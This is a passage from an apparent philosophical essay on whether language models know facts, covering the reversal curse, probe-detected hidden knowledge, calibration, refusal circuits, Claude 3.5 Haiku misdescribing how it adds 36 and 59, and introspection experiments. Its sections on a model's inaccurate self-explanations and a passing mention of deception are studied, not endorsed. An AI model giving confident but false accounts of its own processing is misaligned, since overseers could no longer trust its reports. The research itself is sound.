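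- **Filling in gaps.** Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore words hidden anywhere in a sentence. On invented celebrities, BERT, an older model designed for this task, then answered 86.4% of reverse questions, and Google's Gemma 3 4B answered 45%. If training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, both scored 0%.

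### Evans's generality constraint

Gareth Evans held that having a thought requires more than producing the right words on cue. According to his generality constraint, published posthumously in 1982, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that John is bald and that Harry is happy must also be able to think that John is happy and that Harry is bald. If she couldn't, it would be doubtful that her thought that John is bald was about John at all, rather than a single response to some situation, with no separable parts.

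Philosophers disagree about how much the Generality Constraint requires. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, point out that philosophers have invoked it for different purposes, and try to clarify what it states. *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects a strong version and defends a weaker one.

The evidence is also mixed on whether neural networks recombine what they have learned. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that language models may have "islands" of strongly systematic behaviour without the full generality of human thought. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examines a network that Lake and Baroni presented in 2023 as recombining words systematically, and finds that it fails by their own criteria.

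The constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, not which ones she can recall, so the reversal curse doesn't straightforwardly breach it. A model that reverses "Plato taught Aristotle" when the sentence is in its prompt can evidently handle both names in both positions. But the curse casts doubt on whether the *stored* fact is made of reusable parts. If one part stood for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the model should be able to use it when a question begins with her name. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that transformers often fail to form one consistent representation of a thing across contexts, so they can't join a fact to its reverse.

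### An association, or a fact out of reach

These results could mean that the model has stored an association rather than a proposition. It produces "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" much as someone might finish a jingle without thinking about the product. The best evidence for this is that invented names became no more probable in the reverse direction, and that Coda-Forno and colleagues' models scored zero unless they had been trained to predict the missing name.

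Coda-Forno and colleagues also argue that even the models that succeed store the two directions as separate entries. They compared activations at the point where a model is about to answer, and found that a fact and its reverse remained far apart. This does not settle the question, because a model about to write "Tom Cruise" should be in a different state from one about to write "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", even if both answers draw on the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found no consistent step from each fact to its reverse, though they tested only for linear steps.

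The other reading is that the model knows the fact but can't always retrieve it. People have similar trouble. Most can recite the alphabet but need a moment to say which letter comes before Q, and they often work it out by reciting from L or M. An English speaker learning German may know what *Schmetterling* means when she reads it, yet fail to recall the word when she wants to say "butterfly".

The alphabet is a poor comparison because it is a sequence to recite, not a claim about anything. The German word is a better one, but a learner who has forgotten it will usually recognise it when she hears it and would probably relearn it quickly. Berglund and colleagues note that they know of no human case as stark as a model's complete failure to reverse what it has learned.

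Calderon and colleagues defend the retrieval reading with a recognition test. The models they tested did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions were multiple choice, which resembles the way people recognise an answer they couldn't recall. But multiple choice makes it easy to guess and check. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model given Oasis as an option only has to recall where Oasis first played. A model could therefore pass this test with a purely one-way association.

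Better tests would have to rule out that detour, or look for traces of the fact that don't depend on it:

| Test | If there is only a one-way association | If the fact is stored but hard to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model the reverse direction | It learns as slowly as it would an unrelated pair | It learns faster |
| Ask for a name from a pool too large to guess from, and let the model reason | It fails | It sometimes succeeds |
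| Disable forward recall, then offer multiple choice | It guesses at random | It still does better than chance |
| Change the fact in one direction, in a model that can answer both ways | The other direction stays the same | The other direction changes too |

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that an edit can change the forward direction of a fact and leave the reverse unchanged. However, as with ROME, an edit that responds to Tom Cruise's name might override the model's output without changing whatever the two directions share.

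The evidence currently favors the association reading for facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data. Facts that appear in both orders are harder to classify, because separate entries wouldn't by themselves show that the model has no proposition. Berglund and colleagues cite research suggesting that forward and backward recall depend on different mechanisms in people too. Stronger evidence would be that the entries could contradict each other without affecting the model's output. A person who learned that Tom Cruise's mother was someone else would stop calling him Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

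Many texts say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and many others start with Paris and go on to mention the tower, so a model has probably learned the fact in both directions. The reversal curse is therefore a much bigger problem for the claim that a model knows who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is than for the claim that it knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

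## Answers a model holds but does not give, and names it wrongly takes as known

Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58 bus, and BMW makes an engine called the B58. When researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58, it usually answered "BMW". In 1,000 attempts it sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". Yet a probe that read the model's activations rated "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. If the model knows who makes the bus, it is less able to give the answer than Radford's examinee, who wrote down the right date.

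### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

The bus question comes from an experiment by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, on whether models store more facts than their answers reveal. Because a single answer varies with chance and wording, they collect many possible answers, sort them into correct and incorrect ones, and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs ranked the right way round:

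K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, though the experiment used only one wording each.

K also depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. Internal scores can also use the model's activations. For these, the researchers trained a probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and answer together, and estimates whether the answer is correct. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external one.

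These are the scores for the bus question, leaving out the length-adjusted ones:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
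| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, but "Volvo Buses" is no more likely than any of them, so K is 3/8. Ties don't count, so "Volvo Buses" gets no credit against "BMW Group" in the next column.

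The probe's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a rule as crude as "prefer answers that repeat a word from the question" would also score 8/8 here. The probe also gave even its top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability below one half. K measures only whether the right answers score higher than the wrong ones, which is much weaker than the outright belief that epistemologists usually have in mind.

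The overall results are harder to dismiss. Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all 12 combinations of model and topic, the probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score. On average it was 40% higher, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama-3-8B.

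However, nobody can test every external score. Asking the models whether an answer was correct always worked better than measuring how likely they were to write it, so a better way of asking might reveal some of the knowledge that still seems hidden.

For 56% of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 samples. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list of answers by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

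The probe's training makes these cases more convincing. Its examples of correct answers were the model's own top answers, and its examples of incorrect ones came from sampling that favours unusual outputs. If the probe had only learned to score the model's likely outputs highly, it would have ranked these never-written answers near the bottom.

Hidden knowledge is hard to use, though. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised accuracy only to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

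### Recognising an answer before being able to produce it

The probe read the model's activations after the model had processed a proposed answer, so the experiment shows at most that the model can recognise the right answer.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how models come to be better at checking facts than at stating them, a difference called the generation-verification gap. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease) and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact, with no questions in the training data. During training, they asked the models to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether an incorrect medicine was the cure.

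All the models learned to check the invented facts before they could state them. In most models, the ability to state them eventually caught up, but in the smaller of Microsoft's two Phi-4 models it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Someone who only asked these models for answers would wrongly conclude that they had retained nothing.

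But checking an answer is also easier than producing one. A model that guesses will be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never when it has to produce "Hoibalbali". Checking also takes less information, since a loose association between the medicine and the disease would be enough to accept the right pair and reject an unfamiliar one. Early success at checking therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the proposition that the medicine cures the disease.

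The gap also exists in much larger models. For basketball games played in 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. If the model's judgements of the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in about 18%.

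That makes the model a useful referee, but it doesn't follow that it knows the score whenever it sides with Alice. A model that remembered only which team won could reject any score that put the other team ahead. How much its success means depends on how plausible the wrong scores were. (Rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France, as Davidson and colleagues point out, takes much less than rejecting "London".)

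In another experiment, they retrained the models on sentences that gave a new answer, such as a different cure for the same disease. The models began giving the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, probably because no training sentence had stated that the old answer was now false.

A disease can have more than one cure, so accepting two isn't a contradiction. Music charts are a better test, because only one song can hold a given place in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting the song that held the place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The two songs seem to compete as answers, but a person who remembered the dates only roughly would make the same mistake.

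### What would make a probe's reading the model's belief

A probe may find a state that reliably correlates with correct answers. One objection to calling that state the model's knowledge is that the knowledge may come from the probe. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn facts itself, recover the question from the model's activations, and answer it without using the model's knowledge of the answer.

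Gekhman and colleagues took precautions against the probe learning the facts itself. Their probe is linear, so it only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which leaves little room for storing facts. Increasing its training set from 1,000 questions to 2,000 made almost no difference. They also removed any test questions from the training set and, for questions about marriage, made sure it didn't include the same couple with the spouses reversed.

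So the information about the bus very probably came from the model. But the probe needed labelled examples of right and wrong answers to learn which pattern of activations to look for, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model itself picks out that pattern. The probe, rather than the model, may therefore be what uses the information.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Natural selection favoured people only for leaving descendants, but tracking the truth often helped them do that. Tracking the truth might also help a system predict text.

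Accuracy requires the state to be right about most of what the model should be expected to get right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy is not enough, because in any set of well-settled facts, the true statements also share other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts, none of which contained a negation. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probe had been detecting something other than truth.

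Coherence requires the states to fit together as beliefs should. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and two wordings of the same claim should give the same result. The probe for the Volvo question does poorly on this, giving "Volvo Buses" 47% and "Volvo" 8%, although the researchers counted both as correct. The difference could be defended on the grounds that "Volvo Buses" is more exact. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful.

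Uniformity requires that one method of reading the state work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This criterion seems to reflect what researchers need more than what belief is. A person's beliefs about faces and arithmetic might take quite different forms in the brain and still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They call the criterion pragmatic and say that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single kind of state that represents them.

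Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, as people rely on their beliefs when they act. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend something to carry in the rain. If shifting its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper, that is evidence that the state plays the role of a belief. Real cases are harder to interpret because what a system does also depends on its aims. For example, a model trying to deceive someone would need accurate beliefs to say false things.

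This last criterion is the hardest for hidden knowledge to meet. Gekhman and colleagues didn't intervene on the state that their probe reads, and in the most extreme cases the model never wrote the answer that the state indicated. The model might still use the state for something else, such as checking answers. When asked, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" a 98% probability of being correct, but it gave "BMW Group" the same probability. Someone could shift the state for "BMW Group" towards "incorrect" and see whether the model stopped accepting that answer. Without such evidence, it seems safer to say that the model carries the information, like the courier with the sealed letter, than that it knows the answer.

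### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

There is much better evidence that models use a different state, which reflects whether the model recognises a name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it replies that it can't find a record of him.

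Anthropic's researchers traced these responses to groups of features, which are patterns in a model's activations that researchers can match to a concept. The process works roughly like this:

1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which push further in the same direction.
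3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the features in steps 1 and 2.
4. The question about sport also activates features that favour naming a sport. Once the "can't answer" features are weak enough, these determine the reply.

The default seems to come from the training that turned the model into an assistant. When the same model was given only an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, with no user asking a question, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". One would expect this from next-token training, since such sentences nearly always continue with a sport.

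The researchers then strengthened or suppressed some of these features to see whether the model's reply would change:

| Name in the question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" | The model invents a sport, often chess |
| Michael Batkin | Suppress "can't answer" or "unknown name" | The model invents a sport |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | The model sometimes sounds unsure |
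| Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | Not enough to make the model decline |

The last result was unexpected. Many of the interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have much effect, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The circuit is probably real but unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact, and answer wrongly as a result. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, one model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of its "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by a less famous researcher, so Karpathy's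 fame made a wrong answer more likely.

*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar signals for athletes and films, and shows that they affect whether a model answers. It concludes that models can have "self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. This is a generous use of the word, since a fuel gauge represents how far a car can go, and we don't say the car has self-knowledge, even if it also switches on a warning light. The signals do meet the criterion of use, which hidden knowledge so far does not. But a model that recognises Karpathy only has information about whether it has encountered him, and it needs information about whether it has stored the titles of his papers.

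### Why a false answer can look like recall

Karpathy's invented paper is an example of a more general problem. By separating two kinds of mistake, Cheang and colleagues found that internal states mainly reflect recall. A model may be guessing when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". When it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real association, the same one that gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

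One test for association-driven mistakes blocks attention from the person's name and measures how much the model's output changes. A mistake is classed as association-driven if the output changes more than it does on average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven mistakes and 7,381 other mistakes.

Methods for detecting false answers worked well only on mistakes that were not association-driven. Cheang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random correct answer and a random mistake in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The methods scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on association-driven mistakes and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the others. A model trained to decline refused only 33% of the time on association-driven mistakes, compared with 82% on the others.

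Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the mistakes. They grouped together the mistakes that depend most on the name, so that group was bound to resemble correct recall in that respect. They acknowledge this, but point out that altering the activations directly, which they did not use for sorting, also affected correct answers and association-driven mistakes in similar ways.

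Association-driven mistakes, which are hard to detect, are more common for famous subjects. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 1% of answers were association-driven mistakes and 94% were mistakes with no strong association. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%. Association-driven mistakes therefore made up nearly a third of all mistakes about the most-viewed subjects, compared with about one in a hundred for the least-viewed.

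These results and those of Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe did find a signal for correctness, could both be right. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, where a strong signal of recall can easily be mistaken for a signal of truth. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and trained their probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, so that it wouldn't just learn which questions the model could answer. A model could fail to distinguish true answers about Obama from false ones in general, and still have a state that favours Honolulu over Chicago when both are proposed as his birthplace. Running Gekhman and colleagues' kind of probe on association-driven mistakes would be a good way to find out.

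### Whether models know what they know

Researchers can test whether a model can tell what it knows from what it is guessing by measuring its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Kadavath and colleagues helped to start this line of research in 2022 by asking models whether a proposed answer was true and measuring the probability they gave to "True". The fourth column of the Volvo table uses the same method. Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Cheang and colleagues cite, found that even the best models of the time were poorly calibrated.

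The Volvo table has a small example of bad calibration that is visible even without knowing who makes the bus. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability each. If only one company makes the bus, the two should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 196%.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing what it knows. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and reports 40% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To know what it knows, a model must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is closer to what K measures.

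A model's "yes" can also be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another, even if the model doesn't change. GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of the correct basketball scores and 12% of the incorrect ones. The chance that an accepted score is correct then depends on how often people propose correct scores:

| Proposed scores that are correct | Accepted scores that are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 87% |
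| 10% | 43% |

This is the generality problem again, since the reliability of the process depends on whether its description includes the people asking. It also limits how far a model can improve by checking its own work. On obscure subjects most of its guesses will be wrong, as in the bottom row. The model already found these wrong guesses plausible, so it may well accept more than 12% of them.

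Other results from 2026 are mixed. Davidson and colleagues found that the very small model GPT-5.4 Nano declined most requests to state facts about thinly covered subjects, which was sensible because its answers were almost never right. But it was less cautious when checking someone else's answer. Letting models reason for longer didn't improve their checking overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. These experiments measure when models answer and what they accept, which is only indirect evidence about calibration.

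Sosa's reflective knowledge requires a justified view of one's own competence, and the recognition signal is the closest thing to such a view that researchers have found in these experiments. The signal is reliable for the Eiffel Tower, because a model that recognises the name has almost certainly stored the location too, but it is unreliable for the papers of a moderately famous researcher such as Karpathy. A reliabilist can accept the signal in the first case and reject it in the second. An internalist will object that the model cannot distinguish the two cases, although the weaker "known answer" features for Karpathy suggest that there may be a difference it could use.

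## A model that misdescribes how it adds 36 and 59

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answers 95. Asked how it got that, it describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found that it had used a different method. Its explanation was wrong, which might be a reason to deny that it knew the sum, even though its answer was correct.

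### How the model gets to 95

The model works on the sum along separate paths at the same time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that fixes its last digit:

```
Rough size   one number near 36, one near 60 ---> sum near 92  ---+

+---> 95
Last digit   one ends in 6, one ends in 9    ---> sum ends in 5 --+
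```

The labels are approximate, so numbers near 36 and 60 can lead to a sum near 92. The two-path picture is also a simplification, because Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a third path of intermediate precision in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper.

Neither path would give 95 without the other. The size path favours 92, and the last-digit path has no preference between 85, 95 and 105. Each path raises the scores of the answers it favours, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. With invented scores, it might look like this:

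| Answer | From the size path | From the last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 95 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 105 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right one. An estimate of 89 would be too low, because it is closer to 85 than to 95.

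For the last digit, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. It has features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive, so it responds to x + y when a(x) + b(y) + c > 0. Suppose that a feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Then:

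[a(1) + b(4) + c] + [a(2) + b(3) + c] > 0

The same terms in a different order give:

[a(1) + b(3) + c] + [a(2) + b(4) + c] > 0

At least one of these brackets must be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A model therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers. It first needs features for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9.

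### How researchers traced the sum

Tracing relies on a substitute for part of the model. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a large set of features, 30 million for Haiku, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on active features, so that only a few are active at once.
2. For a single prompt, they keep the model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms wherever the substitute goes wrong, so that it gives exactly the original output.
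3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of these contributions.
4. They discard weak contributions. This typically removes about nine features in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar features by hand and label them.
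6. They change those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step matters because the substitute could reach the same answer in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. The path for rough size was mostly unaffected. But reversing the features for a final 9 produced 91, where 6 + 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

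These interventions support the claim that the paths are separate, but they don't show that the model never carries. Both 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 carry a 1, so a model that used the school method would also have kept the 9 in the tens place. A better test would insert the features for final digits 2 and 4. The school method would then give 86, because there is nothing to carry, while the two paths should give 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to 92. The stronger evidence against carrying so far comes from the researchers' measurements of the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The main size features respond to a range of numbers, such as those near 60, rather than to a tens digit.

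Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours to analyse. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model moves information from one token to another. The researchers chose the published cases from their successes, so the cases show that a model can misdescribe its own method but not how often it does.

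*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Tracing narrows that gap slightly, but it gives the model no more access to its own method.

### Shoppers who explained their choices wrongly

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and said which was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

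Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible one, using common ideas about why people choose things. If the plausible reason happens to be the real one, the report is accurate, but the person has still not observed the cause.

Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's mistake in much the same way. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations of carrying in its training texts. It learned to add through adjustments to its parameters that made correct answers more likely, and it had no text from which to learn what method those adjustments produced. Nothing in this training rewarded the model for giving explanations that matched its method.

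The shoppers' explanations, however, may have been true but incomplete. The last pair a shopper handled may really have seemed softer to her, in which case "it seemed softer" explains her choice but not why the pair seemed softer. Nobody has found a step in Haiku's calculation that corresponds to carrying the 1. But Haiku's explanation is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, while the shoppers' reasons didn't support their choices, because the stockings were the same.

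### Whether the model still knows the sum

Many adults add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. If a man did this so quickly that he later said he had carried the 1, nobody would conclude that he didn't know the sum, because he was wrong only about how he had worked it out.

An internalist might object that knowledge requires more than having a good reason available. A juror who votes to convict out of prejudice, and only afterwards points to the fingerprints, has good evidence but didn't vote because of it. Haiku's proof seems similar, a good reason that didn't produce the answer. But unlike the juror's prejudice, Haiku's actual method is a good way to reach its answer. If a sum is less than 5 away from 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The internalist can still object that the model can't cite this method as its reason, but that objection is about the model's access to the method,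 not whether the method is good.

The model also seems to have learned something more general than a response to "36 + 59". The feature for adding 6 to 9 is active in many texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps the model predict that a period will end at minute 45, because the period began at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, since volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature in the citation with the one for adding 9 to 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same internal state therefore contributes to answers on very different subjects, as a causal common factor in Davies's sense should.

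The model can also use a sum without stating it. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it produces 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9" and also supply the 9 that the multiplication needs. On this evidence, the model's simple sums are more like beliefs as Evans described them, which serve many projects, than like his rat's aversion to one food.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines knowing without relying on self-reports. A system knows a subject, such as addition, if the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit while the system's own description stays the same length. A table of sums doesn't meet this definition because it needs a new entry for every answer. Neither does a circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length, because longer numbers need more circuitry.

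Haiku's mental method seems to fall on the wrong side of this line. With only these two paths, adding eight-digit numbers would require an estimate accurate to within 5 in about a hundred million. The school method works for numbers of any length, and a model can follow it by writing out the steps, at least until it runs out of space. So the method that Haiku wrongly claimed to have used is the one that would give it the better claim to know addition in Choi's sense. (Choi's definition concerns whole subjects, so it doesn't settle whether a system knows a single sum.)

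The false account counts against one kind of knowledge. Someone who wrongly believes that she adds by carrying will expect to do nearly as well on long numbers as on short ones, and will misjudge when to trust her answers. If a model bases its confidence on its account of its method, it will make the same mistake, and so fall short of what Sosa calls reflective knowledge.

### Predicting its own behaviour

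One wrong explanation doesn't show that models can never report on their own processing. Introspection here means access to one's own states by a route that outside observers lack. Felix Binder and colleagues tested for it in 2024 by training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did.

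Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this shows some privileged access, but point out that the model may just be simulating its own response. A woman can predict what she would order at a restaurant by imagining the menu and noticing what appeals to her, without knowing why it does. Similarly, Haiku could do the sum to predict that it would answer 95, which would require no knowledge of the two paths.

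They therefore add a second condition. A report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and it must also come from a state that represents *another internal state*, as "I was guessing" represents the way someone reached an answer. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large might be very accurate, but it wouldn't be introspective, because it would only be reacting to the number, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke.

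This is a demanding notion of introspection, and Singh and colleagues say that other accounts require less. But several experiments fail even the first condition. In one, Ji-An and colleagues used a model's activations to sort sentences about morally acceptable and unacceptable actions into two groups, showed the model examples from each group, and asked it to sort new ones. The model could have succeeded by reading the sentences. When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a grouping that was still based on activations but unrelated to morality, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the larger group.

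Another experiment asked models to predict how strongly they held a stored fact, such as the capital of France, when a prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the right answer from three classes 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the initial vectors for the two names, "France" and the false answer "Rome", scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Because the classifier did this without access to either model's processing of the prompt, the models' scores are not evidence that their predictions were based on that processing.

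### Noticing an inserted concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by adding a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The prompt didn't mention bread, so the model couldn't get the answer from it. Some Claude models, especially Opus 4 and 4.1, could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept.

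Naming the concept is the less impressive part, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Detection means answering yes when there is an injection and no when there isn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured this in Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| Version of the model | Says yes when there is an injection | Says yes when there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
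| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| After that training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The untrained version reports noticing something about 40% of the time whether or not the experimenters have injected anything, so it isn't detecting injections. The assistant misses most injections but never reports one that didn't happen. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Suppressing refusals may help because assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

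The mechanism resembles the default refusal that familiar names switch off. "Gate" features make the model more likely to answer no, and features that respond to unusual activations suppress the gate features. Naming the concept depends on largely different layers.

It is less clear what the model has detected. In an injection trial, "someone has altered my activations" and "something odd is going on" are both true, so a correct yes doesn't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials that were odd for a different reason. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When given "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing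 had happened.

This is good evidence that those models weren't detecting injections as such, but weaker evidence against introspection in general. Someone can be right that a tune is in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio or made it up, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could likewise monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They conclude, fairly, that the current evidence is insufficient. Even a perfect score would not settle Haiku's case, because noticing a foreign concept is very different from describing the steps of an ordinary sum.

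### Training a model to describe its features

If models don't learn to describe their own processing by imitating human explanations, perhaps they need different training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took features of Llama 3.1 8B that other methods had already described, for example as "city names". They trained a copy of the model to produce each feature's description when given the feature's vector in place of a word. They also trained other models to describe the same features.

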